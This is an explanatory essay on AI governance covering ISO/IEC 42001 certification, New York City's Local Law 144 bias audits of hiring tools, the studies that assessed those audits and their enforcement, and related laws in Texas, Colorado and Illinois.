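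Announcements like these can't show how common the certificates are. In its survey for 2024, ISO (2025) counted about 1.47 million certificates for quality management (ISO 9001) and 96,709 for information security (ISO/IEC 27001). The survey's summary lists 16 standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. That standard has many possible customers, since 20% of enterprises in the European Union used AI in 2025, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from the Estonian standards body EVS.

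Public bodies can also set requirements when they buy AI. The European Commission's network of public buyers updated its model contract clauses for this purpose in March 2025. A city that buys a high-risk system can use them to require risk management, documentation and logs before the AI Act's duties for such systems start in December 2027.

Some laws outside the EU protect companies that follow a recognised framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, as enacted in 2025, prohibits a short list of practices, including developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company that discovers a violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. The defence is narrower than the EU's presumption of conformity, because the company has to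 find the problem itself. Its fairness requirements are also weaker, since unequal outcomes alone don't prove intent. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that named ISO/IEC 42001 as well as NIST's framework, but the legislature postponed it in 2025, before it took effect.

National standards bodies also "adopt" international standards by republishing them, as Slovenia's did with ISO/IEC 42001 in May 2026. This makes a standard easier for local firms to buy and cite, but it does not show that any of them follow it.

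### What a certificate covers

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not require an outsider to test a company's AI. In February 2026 ANAB, an American accreditation body, authorised the certification company DQS to issue accredited certificates for the standard (DQS, 2026). ANAB checks that DQS is competent to audit management systems, DQS checks that a company has such a system, and the company checks its own AI.

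Suppose a certified company sells a hiring program. The company's policy requires a bias test before each release and names a manager who must review the result. The test shows that the program selects women at two-thirds the rate of men, an impact ratio of 0.67. The manager writes that the gap probably reflects differences in experience, accepts the risk and schedules another review in a year. An auditor finds the policy, the test, the manager's decision and the date of the next review, so the company can keep its certificate even though the program still selects women at the lower rate.

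The auditor could object if the company had skipped the test or ignored its own limit for the ratio. But a company can set a generous limit, or have a good procedure and still make a bad decision. Auditors also check only a sample of records, and a company may retrain its model soon after the audit.

The customer should also check which organisation and activities the certificate covers. KPMG's member firms obtained their certificates separately, so a client can't assume that its local firm has one.

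### Asking the people affected

Guidance on responsible AI often recommends consulting the people a system will affect. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared that advice with what companies do. They first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, leaving out guidance written by companies. The documents gave five reasons for involving outsiders:

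- to shift some of the power over decisions
- to understand the setting in which people will use the system
- to anticipate risks
- to build understanding and trust
- to let the public scrutinise and monitor the system

Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Companies consulted people mainly for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with rules. Software companies have worked this way for decades. A developer of a hiring program has good reason to ask recruiters what they want, because the recruiters' employers pay for the program, but much less reason to ask rejected applicants, who might want changes that make it slower or more expensive.

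The sample is not representative of the industry. Most respondents came from a website that pays study participants. The site had no filter for AI workers, so the researchers relied on questions about experience. The ten interviewees all volunteered for further research. People interested in consultation were probably more likely to volunteer, which would make the real gap between advice and practice wider than the study found.

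If companies consult outsiders partly to comply with rules, a standard that requires consultation would probably change more than one that recommends it, as the draft European quality management standard does.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of hiring tools, publication of the results and notice to candidates since July 5, 2023, with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The auditor must be independent, and calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

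For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the ratio compares "scoring rates", the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can miss a large gap. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The employer would publish an impact ratio of 0.92 for women. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 14 of them are men, women's interview rate is only 0.43 times men's.

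The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's 2023 rules, a tool falls within the law if the employer does at least one of three things:

- relies on its output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human decision

Two employers could therefore buy the same program and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it needs an audit. An employer that gives the program's score half the weight and two other criteria a quarter each needs one, while an employer that gives the score 40% and a recruiter's rating 60% may not.

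The rules also leave many decisions to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The audit may cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process. A technical standard could settle most of these points.

### What 155 students found

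For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for the audits in late 2023 as a job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer in a random sample of 391, drawn mainly from those that hire Cornell graduates. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%), and 11 employers had published both.

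Wright and colleagues explain that the 95% of employers with no published audit have not necessarily broken the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have hidden the audit in an obscure part of its website, or paid for one and decided not to publish it. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others have broken the law, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

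Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said New York City's law on AI hiring tools didn't apply to them. One of the other three had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found other employers that avoided the tools because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. The law therefore changed what some companies did. That doesn't necessarily help applicants, because the law doesn't require audits of human recruiters, who may be more or less biased than the software.

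Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it, and several had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Keeping a bad result private can be cheaper than publishing it, because the maximum fine for one continuing violation is about $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could be evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more.

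### What the audits left out

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116, covering only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. In this larger set, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone.

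A correctly calculated audit can still be uninformative if its data are poor. Employers may pool their data with other users of the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit with little or no data on its own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the audit reports used test data, and at least one used scores from a random number generator, which would show no bias in almost any tool.

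Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and had to leave them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* other applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

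Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants don't state their sex. The published impact ratio for women is 0.8. If the men's rate stays the same, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53, if all 50 unrecorded applicants are women and the tool rejected them all, to 1.2, if they are all women and it selected them all.

In audits that gave the number of applicants whose group was unknown, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under extreme assumptions, including that all of these applicants came from one group. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is unlikely. If these applicants instead resemble those whose group is known, the share falls to 28%. The audits are therefore too incomplete to clear many of the tools, but that doesn't mean the tools discriminate.

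Comparing each tool's ratios from one year to the next would be a fair way to measure the law's effect. Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, and some of those successors seemed to reuse data from the same period as the earlier reports. Without version numbers or similar details, it was difficult to tell whether an employer had improved its tool, bought a new one or attracted different applicants. Employers also sometimes overwrote an old report with a new one at the same web address, removing the data needed for a comparison.

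### From complaints to enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, at first relied on complaints. This was unlikely to work well, because rejected applicants usually don't know that an employer used a tool, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in June 2025.

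In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city agency's enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency had found one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

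The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including training its staff and, where appropriate, asking companies to demonstrate their tools. It has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. However, the agency is also targeting hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so it will have to divide its attention between these and bias audits.

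Some predictions of tougher enforcement come from people who would profit from it. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of DCI Consulting Group, Timko and Schmidt tell employers to prepare for tougher enforcement. DCI produced a fifth of the audit reports in the Gerchick study.

Since January 1, 2026, Illinois's human rights law has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited uses that discriminate, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). An Illinois employer can therefore break the law if its tool discriminates, whereas Local Law 144 requires only an audit, publication of the results and notice.

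### One system before and after

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) studied an AI system from an art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's expression and the film changes in response. They rebuilt the original model and assessed its reliability and fairness with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire, not a formal standard. They then fixed the problems they had found and repeated the assessment.

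| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with four emotions to choose from | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| The model's average confidence in its answers | 27% | 78.7% |
| Adjustable numbers in the model | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Original images in the dataset | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Labels for sex, race and age | None | Added |

Accuracy rose by 14 percentage points, but the catalogue may not have caused the improvement. The new model was more than 170 times as large, and a competent team might have enlarged it without the catalogue. The two accuracy figures also come from different sets of images. A better study would give a second team the same time and budget but no catalogue, then test both models on the same images of faces.

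The catalogue's effect on fairness testing is easier to see. The original data had no information about sex, race or age, so the team added labels to make the comparison between groups that the catalogue asked for. Accuracy was 45.6% for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The team couldn't find more images of older people, and decided that this group was not the installation's main audience. The system still passed on fairness in the team's assessment of its own work. Autischer and colleagues say that the gap would need fixing before certification for other uses.

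Management standards in other fields have a longer record. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel used a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies to compare those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and the survivors' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Better-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, and comparing similar companies can only partly correct for this.

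The results on injuries are the most relevant to AI, because injuries harm workers more directly than they harm the company. A management standard could similarly help an AI company keep its customers while doing little for rejected applicants. But a standard aimed at harm to people might do more, since ISO 9001 was not primarily a safety standard.

### Does certification give companies cover?

Critics worry that a certificate or audit makes a company look responsible while its systems stay the same. Some evidence from New York supports this. One vendor said that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't appear to include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in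 which that auditor had failed a tool.

Defenders can reply that records make later enforcement possible. The Comptroller found 17 potential problems because 32 companies had published something to check. In the invented example of the certified company, an investigator could see from the records that a named manager knew about the ratio of 0.67 and accepted it. Without a management system, the company might not have run the test or named a manager whom the investigator could question.

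This reply is convincing for companies that keep honest records, but New York's law made it too easy to keep none. An employer that published a poor ratio risked a lawsuit, but it could avoid attention by deciding that the law didn't apply to it. Requiring employers to tell the city about hiring tools they use but consider exempt would largely solve this problem. The agency could then check a sample of those claims. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers submit every audit to a public archive, which would stop them from quietly replacing old results.

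Who pays the auditor also matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues reported a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

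New York could assign and pay bias auditors in the same way, but it might not get the same result. The plants in Gujarat had a legal limit to meet and a regulator who could punish them for exceeding it. An honest auditor in New York would produce a more accurate impact ratio, but Local Law 144 would let the employer keep using the tool.
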